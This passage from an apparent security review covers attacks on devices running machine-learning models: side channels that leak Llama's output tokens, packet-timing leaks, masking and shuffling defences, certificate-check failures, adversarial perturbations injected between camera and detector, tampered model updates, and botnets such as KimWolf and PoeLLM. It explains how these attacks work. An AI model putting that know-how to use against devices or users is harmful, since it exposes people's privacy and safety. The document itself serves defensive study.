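To cover the rest of the vocabulary, the team trained another model to estimate the hidden state from the trace. Because Llama's weights are public, an attacker can multiply the estimate by the same table and rank every token. For the 50 trained words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words left out of training, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67.0% of cases, with a median rank of 54.

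Random guessing would put the right token in the top 100 less than 0.1% of the time, so the emissions carry information about new words. The 67.0% was the best top-100 result among five training methods that the researchers compared on these words, but that method never put the right token in the top five. Another method put it in the top five 7.3% of the time, but in the top 100 only 28.2% of the time. With this accuracy, an attacker might learn the general subject of a reply but could not read it. Knowing the surrounding words might help an attacker choose among the candidates, but this experiment could not show that because each reply contained only one keyword.

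### How close was this to a real conversation?

The researchers made the Raspberry Pi much easier to measure than one in normal use. They fixed its clock speed, so the multiplication always took about the same time. They also modified the software to send an electrical signal when the multiplication started, which told them exactly where to cut the trace. An attacker would have to find that point from the emissions alone. The researchers say an attacker could use pattern matching to align the traces without the signal, and they suggest more specialised equipment to handle changing clock speeds, but they report no results for either method.

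The prompt was fixed too. For the 50-word test, the team prompted the model to say "hello" and the keyword, so the keyword was always the second token. It did compare the model's hidden states under 17 prompts. Their average similarity was 0.822 for the same word with different prompts and 0.712 for different words with the same prompt. This suggests that the word affects the hidden states more than the prompt does, but the difference is modest, and hidden states are easier to tell apart than their emissions.

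An attacker would also train the classifier on one device and use it on another. In the experiment, the training and test traces came from the same collection, so the 97.2% result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a second board, on a different day or with the probe in a slightly different place. The probe sat on the underside of the circuit board, directly below the processor, so "physical proximity" here means opening the device's case or hiding a probe inside it.

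Alhalawani and colleagues also report reconstructing the user's prompt. Their system recovered the exact keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, and the reconstructed prompts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals. The threat is smaller than these figures suggest, because the prompt already contained the word that the model was about to say, and the examples all ask for "hello" followed by a keyword. Someone asking about a symptom would use words that don't appear in the answer, and those are much harder to recover.

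The study weakens the claim that keeping a conversation on a device keeps it private. It shows that the words affect the device's emissions enough for a trained classifier to tell the words apart. How well this would work on an unmodified device is still unknown.

### Leaks that need no probe

Software can exploit some side channels. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small store of recently used data, and a malicious program can time its own memory accesses to learn which entries another program has used. Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to 40% of English text from a language model this way, according to Alhalawani and colleagues. The attacker needs a program on the device, so the attack mainly threatens home hubs and small computers that run software from several sources, rather than simple sensors, which usually run only their manufacturer's program.

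If the model is on a server, an attacker can watch the connection. Encryption hides a packet's contents but usually not its length or timing. A chatbot or voice assistant that streams its answer may send each token in its own packet, and the packet sizes then reveal the token lengths. For an answer that begins "You may be pregnant", the tokens might be 3, 4, 3 and 9 characters long, including the spaces, and encryption adds a fixed amount to each packet. Many sentences share that pattern, but a long answer has a more distinctive one, and the delays between packets add further clues.

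*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) uses the sizes and delays of encrypted packets to infer the topic of a user's prompt. It doesn't decrypt the conversation or recover the exact words. Anyone who can observe the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, can carry out the attack without equipment near the device, which makes it a more realistic threat to ordinary users than a probe on a circuit board.

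Other devices also leak information through the timing of their traffic. A doorbell that uploads video only when something moves reveals when people come and go, even to an observer who can't see the video. Padding packets to a standard size and sending them at regular intervals would hide these patterns, but it would add data and delay. The extra transmissions are hardest on battery-powered devices because they use energy even when there is no new data to send.

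### Hiding the numbers with masking

A manufacturer can defend against a probe by weakening the signal or making it less useful. Metal shielding would stop the leakage that *Kraken* measured at a distance, but someone who can open the device can remove the shield. Activation functions that always take the same time remove the timing clues that Batina and colleagues found. Neither measure prevents correlation analysis close to the chip, but masking is designed to.

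Masking splits each secret number into random parts and computes on the parts separately. Suppose one of the model's weights is 3 and the chip uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. The device picks a random number, say 200, and replaces the weight with 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, it calculates 5 × 200 = 1,000, which wraps to 232, and 5 × 59 = 295, which wraps to 39. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the correct answer.

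The next inference uses a different random number. Each part is equally likely to have any value, so a measurement of one part has no correlation with the weight. An attacker has to combine measurements of both parts from the same run, which normally takes many more traces. *Kraken* uses a related technique when it combines moments, but does so to reduce the number of measurements needed on an unmasked chip.

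Addition and multiplication by a known input are easy to mask. ReLU is harder, because it depends on whether the total is negative and neither part reveals that. Masking a whole network therefore usually requires special circuits. Narkthong and Xu (2025) report in *PermuteV* that two masked designs used 173.5% and 436.4% more logic than their unprotected versions. They put the loss of speed at only 3.5%, so masking mainly increases the size of the chip. That increase is large for a cheap sensor, and a manufacturer can't add the circuits to devices it has already sold.

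For a long time, there was also little evidence of how well such protections resist attack. In her 2021 survey, Méndez Real knew of no attack on a neural network protected against side-channel attacks.

### Changing the order with shuffling

Shuffling changes when the device uses each number, but not the numbers themselves. A network can usually add its products in any order, so the device picks a new order for each inference. If a weight can be used at any of N moments, a measurement at one fixed moment captures it in only one of every N runs on average. The correlation falls to roughly 1/N of its unshuffled value, so an attacker needs about N² times as many traces, or 256 times as many for 16 positions.

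*PermuteV* builds shuffling into a small processor. To save space, it starts at a random point and shuffles steps in blocks of four or eight instead of shuffling the whole list at once. This took 4.1% more logic with blocks of four and 6.4% more with blocks of eight. An earlier design by the same group, ShuffleV, slowed programs by 13.7–41.8%. Narkthong and Xu argue that PermuteV has almost no effect on speed because the loop contains the same number of instructions, but they give no measured figure.

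In the test, the processor computed a sum of 16 products. Without protection, an attacker could recover each weight with between 22 and about 1,100 traces. With shuffling, a realistic attacker, who has to recover the weights in sequence, got only the first one within a million traces. Recovering that first weight took 50,000 traces with blocks of four but 5,238 with blocks of eight, so larger blocks did not always improve protection.

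The researchers also tested an unusually strong attacker who already knew all the weights before the one under attack. This attacker recovered 10 of the 16 weights with blocks of four, but only 4 with blocks of eight. The last weight was always exposed, because the final total is the same in any order. Longer sums gave better protection, and real networks often have hundreds of products in each sum.

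These results are good for such a small addition to a chip, but the test covered one loop, not a complete model. It also stopped at a million traces. *BarraCUDA* used up to 20 million, so an attacker who collected more traces might recover more.

### Protecting a chip that already exists

A manufacturer that has already chosen its chip can't redesign it. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for running models on devices. The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between alternatives, which rules out ordinary shuffling.

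The method trains several versions of each layer, which do the same job with different weights, and selects one at random for each inference. The versions also change at random during training, so each learns to work with every version of the other layers. The chip cannot skip the unused versions, so for convolutional layers it calculates every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds them up.

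This protection made inference take between 2.58 and 5.57 times as long, depending on the model and the number of versions. An EfficientNet model with only two protected layers took 62.0 milliseconds instead of 19.5, which would still be fast enough for a doorbell. The protected models lost at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy.

The team measured the remaining leakage with the same kind of t-score that *BarraCUDA* used to find its targets. In a small network with two versions of each layer, the peak score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101. A t-score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an attacker would need about ten times as many traces to detect the leak as clearly. The first layer gained almost no protection, as its score fell only from 155 to 152.

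With eight versions and training that pushed them much further apart, most of the second layer's scores fell below the threshold of 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above it. The first layer still reached 42. These scores came from 20,000 traces, while the earlier ones came from 100,000. With 100,000 traces, the score of 42 should rise to about 94, and the second layer would probably be clearly above the threshold. A score below the threshold at 20,000 traces is therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker who can record for days.

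A lower t-score also doesn't show how many weights an attacker could still recover. If a layer switches between two versions, a correlation attack might find two weaker matches instead of one strong one, and either version would be enough for an attacker trying to steal the model.

Kurian and colleagues attribute the high scores in the first layer to the input, which the defence does not disguise. The device processes the same photograph, recording or heart rate whichever weights it uses. The defence makes the manufacturer's model harder to steal but does little to protect the user's privacy.

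## What can someone in the middle of a connection change?

An attacker on the path between two parts of a system can alter data, replay old data or drop data, unlike one who only measures a device's emissions or records its traffic. A model that works correctly may then give a wrong answer because its input was false, or its correct answer may never reach the owner.

### Four places along the doorbell's path

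A doorbell's frames travel from the image sensor to the processor and, in many products, on to a server. The alert then goes to the owner's phone. New machine-learning models and firmware (the device's built-in software) arrive over a separate connection. The table lists what an attacker could do at each point if nothing protected the data.

| Place | Read | Alter | Replay | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
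| Between sensor and processor | Raw frames | Individual pixel values | Old frames of an empty doorstep | Frames, so the detector has no input |
| Between device and server | Video and account details | Video on its way to the server's model | Earlier footage | Uploads |
| On the path of an update | The model itself | Weights, settings or program code | An old version with a known flaw | A security fix |
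| Between model and user | Descriptions of who came and when | "Person" into "package" | An old alert or command | The alert |

An attacker can replay or drop data without knowing anything about the model. Reading the data can be serious at every place, but the last one is the most convenient for an eavesdropper, because a short written description is easier to search than hours of video.

### How an attacker gets into the middle

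An attacker usually has to open the device or infect it with malicious software to reach the link between sensor and processor. The other three places are on a network, which an attacker can reach in several ways.

An attacker can get into the middle of a connection by setting up a false access point. *Man-in-the-middle attacks against IoT devices* (De Angelis, 2024) gives the example of a network whose name closely resembles that of a coffee shop's Wi-Fi. Anyone who joins it sends all their traffic through the attacker. A home network with a password is harder to imitate, because the router and the device each have to prove that they know the password.

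Company networks often use certificates to let devices check that they are joining the real network. Appana and Vanhoef (2026), in *Secure Trust On First Use for Enterprise Wi-Fi*, note that many setup guides tell users to turn this check off. An attacker can then set up a false access point with the right name, record a login and work out the password later. They cite a finding that one in five devices leaked its credentials.

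All traffic entering or leaving the house already passes through a hijacked router. An attacker can also redirect traffic inside the local network. A device finds the router by requesting its hardware address, and the basic protocol cannot verify the reply. Another device, such as a hijacked smart plug, can send a false reply and receive the doorbell's traffic.

### What a certificate check should prevent

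Being on the path should gain the attacker little, because most connected devices use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. When a device connects, the server presents a certificate, a file that links the server's name to a public key. The device should check at least three things:

- An authority that the device trusts has vouched for the certificate, directly or through a chain of other certificates.
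- The certificate names the server that the device wanted to reach.
- Everyone who signed a certificate in the chain had permission to issue one.

The server also proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session. If the device skips the checks, an attacker can present a different certificate, open one connection to the device and another to the real server, and pass data between them. Both connections are encrypted, but the attacker has the keys to both.

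Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing a message. Suppose a doorbell sends 1 for "person" and 0 for "nobody", and encrypts this bit by flipping it whenever a secret bit is 1. An attacker who flips the encrypted bit turns "person" into "nobody" without learning the secret. TLS prevents this with message authentication, which attaches a tag to each message. In simplified form:

tag = MAC(key, position, message)

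MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess succeeds once in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The position is the message's place in the sequence, so a message replayed later in the same connection is also rejected.

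### Devices that accept the wrong certificate

In *IoTLS*, Paracha, Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested how 32 consumer devices responded to bad certificates. A device opens many connections when it starts, so they restarted the devices with smart plugs and answered those connections in place of the real servers. Seven devices accepted every kind of bad certificate in the test, including a self-signed one, which anyone can make. Four Amazon devices rejected the other kinds but accepted a genuine certificate issued for a different server. An attacker could get such a certificate by registering any web address.

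Of the 32 devices, 11 allowed interception. A Zmodo doorbell was vulnerable with all six servers it contacted, while each of the Amazon devices was vulnerable with only one of the 8 to 21 it contacted. Paracha and colleagues found sensitive data in the connections of seven vulnerable devices. They reported the problems to the manufacturers, and one confirmed that it had released a fix. Another treated the matter as outside its vulnerability programme, and two replied that the exposed information was not sensitive.

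Newer tests have found the same fault. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, replaced the certificates on connections from 40 devices sold in China, and 23 of them kept communicating normally with at least one server. The decrypted traffic included device logs and a field that may have held a device's secret key. The fault affected a smaller share of servers, 38 of the 106 that the devices contacted. The share of vulnerable devices was higher than in 2021 (58% against 34%), but this doesn't show that the problem is growing, because the two studies tested different products in different countries.

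The Chinese study also shows that the amount of encryption is a poor measure of security, because it doesn't indicate who holds the keys. On average, about 75% of the doorbells' traffic was encrypted, only 1% was clearly unencrypted, and the rest was unclassified.

Mandalari's *Still Smart, Still Insecure* reports a smaller test in which a Meross plug, a Wiz bulb and a Google Chromecast accepted forged certificates, while bulbs from Yeelight, Lepro and LIFX refused them, which shows that cheap devices can check certificates properly. Several products also accepted recorded commands when the testers replayed them. Oksman's 2024 talk, *Defeating PlayStation 5 Network Encryption*, described using decades-old techniques to find about 200 applications with faulty checks on phones, computers and IoT devices.

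The encryption itself has improved. *IoTLS 2.0* (2026) repeated the 2021 analysis on 22 comparable devices. Support for outdated versions of TLS had fallen from 45% to 9.1%, although 86.4% of the devices still accepted weak encryption methods. Even a modern version of TLS does not protect the connection if the device agrees on its keys with an impostor.

Such flaws also affect the connection between the server and the user. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-9293* (2026) describes TP-Link phone apps that could accept an untrusted server, which would let an attacker on the path read or change what the owner sees. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-15557* covers a similar flaw in a TP-Link Tapo home hub.

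### When the check itself is broken

A device can check a server's certificate and still accept a forgery if its software has a bug. In April 2026, the makers of wolfSSL, a small TLS library common in IoT devices and routers, disclosed such a flaw. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes it as allowing forged certificates for any server. The library did not check the length of the digest, a short value computed from the certificate's contents, so it could accept a signature over a digest too short to prove the certificate was genuine.

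INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 in its notice *CVE-2026-5194* (2026). Devices were vulnerable only if their version of the library also had certain other signature methods switched on. GCVE's public record (2026) listed no known exploitation as of 21 April.

BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older products may never receive the fix. Buyers often can't tell how long a product will get updates. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, in *Missing, Present and Conflicting*, examined 34,187 product pages in the European market. Dutch retailers gave an update period for up to 92% of devices, Amazon for fewer than 1% and Temu for none. The stated periods ranged from one to eight years. A fix to a standard TLS library also may not work for products with customised software. Dong, Shu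 and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Scenes*, found that many IoT manufacturers use TLS libraries that match no known version.

### One change for every frame

Most of the attacks described so far would work against any connected device. Against a machine-learning model, an attacker in the middle can also add an adversarial perturbation to the data in transit.

An ordinary perturbation suits only one image, and live video leaves little time to compute another for each frame. As with the LoRa packets, the attacker can instead use a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many inputs. With x₁ to xₙ for a set of sample frames and y₁ to yₙ for the correct outputs, the attacker looks for one d that solves:

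maximise (1/n) × Σ L(w, xᵢ + d, yᵢ) with ‖d‖∞ ≤ e

This is the earlier formula with the loss averaged over all the samples. The attacker can spend hours on this calculation in advance. During the attack, a computer only has to add d to each frame. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, so video at 10 frames a second takes about 9.2 million additions a second, which even a very small computer can do easily.

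*TOG* (2020) applied the idea to object detectors. Its attacks could make a detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. It also reports that a universal perturbation made for one detector can work on another, so an attacker may not need the victim's exact weights.

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) had already placed a second neural network, trained to remove the perturbation, in front of the model. Work on devices has been more limited. In 71 papers on on-device inference from 2019 to 2025, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence aimed at adversarial attacks, although about a third of the attack papers were about such attacks.

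### Changing the picture between camera and detector

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put a small computer between a USB camera and a second computer running the detector. The small computer received the camera's images, added a perturbation and passed them on. It appeared to the second computer as an ordinary camera. The attacker didn't need to break into the detector's operating system, and a change in viewing angle could not distort the perturbation as it would a printed pattern.

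They computed the universal perturbation against the detector YOLO, with full knowledge of its weights, using a 30-second clip from one map in a driving simulator. They then tested it on that map and six others with different roads, weather and light. The table compares their perturbation after 100 rounds of training with one made by the *TOG* method.

| Result | Wu and colleagues | TOG |
|---|---|---|
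| Average boxes per frame, training map | 346 | 2.7 |
| Average boxes per frame, other maps | 25–100 | 0.7–3.2 |
| Share of boxes also present without the attack, training map | 0.08% | 43% |
| Share of boxes also present without the attack, other maps | 0.3–11% | 65–97% |

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to taking smaller and smaller steps during training. The perturbation worked on scenes it was not made for, though less well than on the training map. The percentages in the last two rows are harder to interpret because hundreds of false boxes increase the total. The share of original boxes would therefore fall sharply even if the detector still found every real object.

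The same method can remove boxes, which would be more useful to a burglar, but these figures cover only adding false boxes. The researchers also tested computing a separate perturbation for each frame. This ran at 12.44 frames a second, faster than their video's 10, but it needed a desktop graphics card.

An attacker who controls the cable could often hide a burglar more simply by replaying a recording of an empty doorstep. This would work against any detector, without its weights or any calculation. A perturbation is worth the effort mainly if someone is also watching the video and would notice that the scene had stopped changing. Adding one on the way to a server would be harder because video on a network is usually compressed. The attacker would have to decode the video, add the perturbation and compress it again, and the compression could remove some of the faint detail that the attack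 depends on.

Other researchers have moved the attack to different parts of the device. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021), Sadi, Talukder and colleagues simulated malicious software that adds the noise inside the chip that runs the model. A defence that inspects the incoming image would miss it, because the image is still clean. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) examines electromagnetic interference with a camera's signals, which requires no computer on the cable.

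The most recent example, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), describes malware inside a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. An attacker activates the malware from a distance with a modulated signal, and the malware inserts the shape of a walking person into the measurements. In one recording, the detector reported the false person in every frame where it walked. In a longer recording from another place, it did so in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%). The malware didn't need an adversarial perturbation, because the detector was correctly recognising a person-like shape in false data.

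### A replaced update changes every later answer

An attacker has to stay on the path to keep changing a live feed, but can leave after delivering one false model update. Every later answer then comes from the attacker's model, even when nobody has tampered with the input. That model could work normally for months, except that it fails to detect people who carry a certain pattern. The attacker may not have to alter the weights, since editing a settings file was enough to make a Wyze camera report a person as a package.

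Severity scores support this ranking. Huckelberry and colleagues give both man-in-the-middle attacks and tampering with model updates 7.5 out of 10, the highest score in their survey. Only update tampering causes a serious loss of secrecy, correctness and availability together. The tie seems to be an error, because the standard formula gives 6.8 for the ratings they assign to the man-in-the-middle attack, which would leave update tampering alone in first place.

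*SUIT* (Usman, Süren and Asplund, 2026) examined update traffic from ten smart-home devices in a laboratory and from a larger set of recorded traffic. A substantial share of it was unencrypted, and most of the connections that used TLS relied on weak methods. A summary of the work, *Security of Update-related IoT Traffic Evaluation*, adds that the loss of confidentiality has worsened over the past five years. Anyone on the path could copy a model sent this way. Whether they could also replace it depends on what the device checks before installing it.

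The main protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a digest of the update, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The device recalculates the digest and checks the signature with a public key installed at the factory. An attacker who changes even one weight can't produce a matching signature without the private key. This protection works even if the connection is unencrypted or someone has taken over the download server. The signature has to cover the settings and the intended product as well as the weights, or an attacker could combine genuine parts that don't belong together.

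A signature doesn't show that an update is recent. Suppose a doorbell runs version 12, and version 9 had a faulty certificate check. The attacker can send version 9, whose signature is still valid, and then exploit the fault. Rollback protection prevents this by including the version number in the signed data. The device stores the highest number it has installed, in memory that software can't reset, and refuses anything lower. An attacker can still block version 13, so the device also needs a way to detect that it has gone too long without hearing from the manufacturer, such as a signed message with an expiry date.

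A valid signature shows where a model came from but doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. If attackers steal the manufacturer's private key, they can sign updates that every device will accept. The manufacturer may also sign a model that already contains a backdoor, or one that has been corrupted by false training updates from hijacked devices. The software that checks signatures can also fail, as it did in wolfSSL. Checking an update on arrival doesn't protect the stored copy from later changes, and guarding against those changes is one purpose of secure boot.

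### Does encryption solve the problem?

Encryption with proper certificate checks and message authentication prevents an attacker between the device and the server, or between the server and the user, from reading, changing or replaying messages. The attacker can still see the messages' sizes and timing. Each encrypted connection ends at the server, so if the server's model needs unencrypted video, someone who controls the server can usually see and change that video too.

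The smallest devices may lack even this protection. *TLS/DTLS 1.3 Profiles for the Internet of Things* (Tschofenig, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of the current standard for devices with limited resources, so Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that TLS is impossible to implement on the smallest devices is too strong as a general rule. In *CertifIoT*, Mandalari, Palmese and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking by hand whether one device follows such rules can take months, and they propose automating the work on the home gateway.

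Encryption keeps a model update secret in transit, but the device still needs a signature to verify the file and rollback protection to reject older versions. Even encryption at all four places cannot stop an attacker from dropping data. The owner can only detect that data is missing, for example through regular check messages like those that reveal jamming.

The link between the sensor and the processor is the least protected. TLS begins only after the processor has received the frame, so it doesn't protect against earlier changes. If the camera chip authenticated each frame, the processor could detect tampering by a computer on the cable, but not by malware in the sensor, which would authenticate its own false data. Authentication also wouldn't help if the attacker changed the light before it reached the sensor. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) did this by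 placing a mostly transparent sticker over a camera's lens, which acted as a universal perturbation on everything in view. In 49.6% of cases, the sticker made image classifiers give the wrong label that the researchers had chosen.

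## What do botnets gain from machines that run models?

Encryption does little against an attacker who controls the device at one end of the connection. Someone who hijacks a doorbell, for example, can read or change data after the doorbell decrypts it or before the doorbell encrypts it. Botnet operators have taken over millions of cameras, routers and TV boxes, which in principle lets them control any model on those devices. So far they have mainly used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic and to rent out the owners' internet connections.

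### From a weak password to a rented device

Most IoT botnets grow when the operator's software scans the internet for devices that accept remote logins and tries common passwords on them, or exploits a known flaw that the owner has not patched. The software then installs a program suited to the device's processor. That program contacts a command-and-control server and waits for commands. The operator can then use the device or sell access to it.

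Mirai set this pattern in 2016. It tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras, video recorders and routers whose owners had never changed them. Its author published the source code the same year, and other criminals have built on it since. One descendant, Evooo1Bot, turns devices into lasting relays for other people's traffic, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*.

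Old methods of infecting devices still work. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet that its operators advertise on the messaging service Telegram. It spreads through weak passwords for Telnet, an old and unencrypted way of logging in remotely, and through known flaws, including a router bug from 2018. Researchers counted about 2,015 active bots in mainland China over six days in September 2026. FlyLegit starts again after a reboot, unlike the original Mirai, which a restart removed. It also shuts down competing programs to keep the device's resources for itself.

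The operators replace the malware's delivery servers about once a week and about five control servers a month, so anyone who blocks known addresses has to keep updating the list.

### How KimWolf got behind the router

A home router normally hides the devices behind it from scans like Mirai's. KimWolf, a botnet that grew to about two million devices in late 2025, got around this by renting access to home networks.

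KimWolf is closely related to an older botnet, Aisuru. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports in *Kimwolf v7* that the same operators maintain both. Aisuru has infected Linux-based IoT devices since August 2024, and KimWolf infects Android devices, which the operators began targeting a year later. However, the journalist Brian Krebs reports that a different group appears to run Aisuru (Krebs on Security, 2026), so it is unclear how much the botnets' operators overlap.

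About two-thirds of KimWolf's devices were unofficial Android TV boxes, which cost between $40 and $400 and are often advertised as giving free access to paid video. Digital photo frames were another target. Many of these products ship with Android Debug Bridge switched on. Engineers use this diagnostic feature to configure devices remotely, and on these boxes it accepts commands from the local network without a password.

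The operators reached that network through residential proxies. A proxy company pays for, or secretly installs, software that relays its customers' traffic through ordinary homes, so that the traffic seems to come from those homes. Krebs gives the example of a guest who joins the home Wi-Fi with a phone containing such software, perhaps hidden in a free app. The home's connection then appears in the proxy company's catalogue, and anyone can rent it.

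A proxy customer should be able to send traffic only out to the internet, and most proxy companies blocked requests for local addresses. KimWolf's operators got around this block by registering domain names that pointed to local addresses. They then sent requests through the phone into the home network to find devices with the debug feature on. The TV box and the photo frame could both be part of the botnet by the time the guest left.

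Synthient, a security firm that tracks proxy networks, examined the proxy pool of IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy company. *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, the firm's report, found that 67% of the exposed Android devices in the pool accepted commands without authentication, and that vulnerable devices were infected within minutes of joining. IPIDEA closed the security gap on 28 December 2025 and blamed an old testing module. The Hacker News reports that Google disrupted IPIDEA's network in January 2026, using legal action against dozens of its domains.

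An attacker on another continent can therefore rent the same access to a local network that a guest on its Wi-Fi has. Offices have the same problem. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* found that nearly 25% of the customers of the company's cloud security service had made queries to KimWolf's domains. Infoblox takes these queries as a sign of proxy software on those networks, which is less serious than an infection but gives KimWolf's operators a chance to cause one.

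### How many devices?

Counting the devices in a botnet is difficult because researchers mostly see internet addresses. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week for the KimWolf botnet but estimated that it had a little over 2 million devices. Home internet addresses change, so one TV box can appear as several. Counting only the devices online at one moment undercounts them, since people switch their TV boxes off at night. XLab, the research team of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, estimated that KimWolf had at least 1.8 million devices.

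Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* cites estimates of one to four million infected devices for Aisuru and KimWolf combined. The range is so wide that a claim of growth or decline means little unless the same team counted the same way both times.

### What grew back after March 2026

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized internet domains and servers used to control the botnets Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators at the same time. The US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts the four botnets' combined size at more than three million devices, mostly IoT devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from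 the targets of their attacks.

Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running the KimWolf botnet. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). In a related action, US authorities targeted services behind 45 platforms that sold DDoS attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*.

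Earlier attempts to cut off KimWolf had not lasted. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, began blocking traffic to the control servers of KimWolf and a second botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025, and blocked more than 550 of them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026) describes how the operators moved to a new address after one block. Synthient's founder told Krebs that after another takedown the botnet grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, by infecting home devices through IPIDEA again.

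The operators also prepared for the next seizure. Version 7 of KimWolf, which Unit 42 found six weeks before the March operation, looks up its control servers through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain registrar can delete the record. If that fails, it tries a hidden address on the Tor anonymity network.

The number of very large floods gives a rough idea of what happened next. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, blocked 130 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The company links the later fall to the March operation, but the timing fits badly, because the number of attacks rose sixfold in the quarter immediately after it. Russia also had only a brief respite, with attacks falling 26% in April but reaching 94% above their March level by May, according to figures from a protection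 company in CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026).

These figures don't show that the same four botnets returned. Cloudflare names newer ones, including Evooo1Bot and Dysphoria, and Mirai-type traffic still made up nearly half of the bytes it filtered at its August peak. Seizing a control server also leaves the vulnerable TV boxes in place. They still accept commands without a password, so another operator can infect them the same way.

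The operation left some large botnets untouched. In November 2026, Google and other companies dismantled one of them, a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes sold with the malware already installed, Krebs on Security reports. The same month, XLab and its partners took over a main control domain of GreedyRat, which had been hijacking TV boxes for at least four years. They warned that its operators could regain control through the boxes' firmware updates, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026).

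### What control of a device allows

An operator with full control of a device can do five things with its model. The table's last column gives the closest non-theoretical example for each, and only the last example involves a botnet.

| Action | What the operator could gain | Nearest documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | White-box knowledge of every unit with the same weights | Thieves copied the models of a Flock camera after pulling it down by hand |
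| Replace or alter it | Wrong answers that last until someone reinstalls the software | Researchers edited a Wyze camera's settings so that it reported a person as a package |
| Feed it false inputs | An empty doorstep on screen while a burglar stands there | Researchers' malware inserted a walking person into a LiDAR's measurements |
| Suppress its alerts | A correct detection that the owner never hears about | Burglars have allegedly blocked alerts with jammers, without hijacking the camera |
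| Use the processor | Free computing power | The operator of PoeLLM mines cryptocurrency on other people's servers |

Botnet malware often has the access that these actions require. On the TV boxes, the debug feature gave KimWolf's operators unrestricted administrative rights. GreedyRat accepts 24 commands, including ones to install and remove apps, which would be enough to remove an app that contains a model and install an altered copy.

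A device would limit the damage by keeping its model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the software. A hijacker may then be unable to copy or change the weights. But camera frames still enter that environment, and answers still leave it, through ordinary software, so the hijacker could supply an old frame or delete the alert without touching the model.

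A botnet's size matters most for floods of traffic, and it could also matter for corrupting a model that many devices train together. An attacker who wants to steal a detector needs only one camera of the right type. Hiding a burglar takes control of the particular camera at that house, which the botnet may not include.

It is also unclear how many hijacked devices run a model worth attacking. Most of the devices in KimWolf were TV boxes, which do not run models such as a detector that watches a door. Web cameras and video recorders are more likely to run one, but the Justice Department does not say how many of those hijacked analysed their own video.

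### Campaigns against machines that serve models

In 2026, several botnet operators targeted computers that run language models or connect people to them. Most of these computers are servers, which have faster processors than a smart doorbell and often hold passwords for other services.

The cryptomining botnet PoeLLM has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Many ran outdated versions of Ollama, a program for running language models locally, or LiteLLM, which passes requests on to different models. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, the malware finds its control server by reading a poem on the code-sharing site GitHub and converting four words at fixed places into the four numbers of the server's address. The operator has edited the poem 11 times,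 and each edit sent the infected machines to a new server.

The infected servers mine cryptocurrency and scan for further victims. Some have recently started targeting login pages, which Black Lotus Labs interprets as an early experiment in guessing passwords from many machines at once. The victim's language model is irrelevant to mining. The operator also broke into hundreds of servers running a PDF converter, so it seems to have targeted the AI software mainly because that software was exposed and had known flaws.

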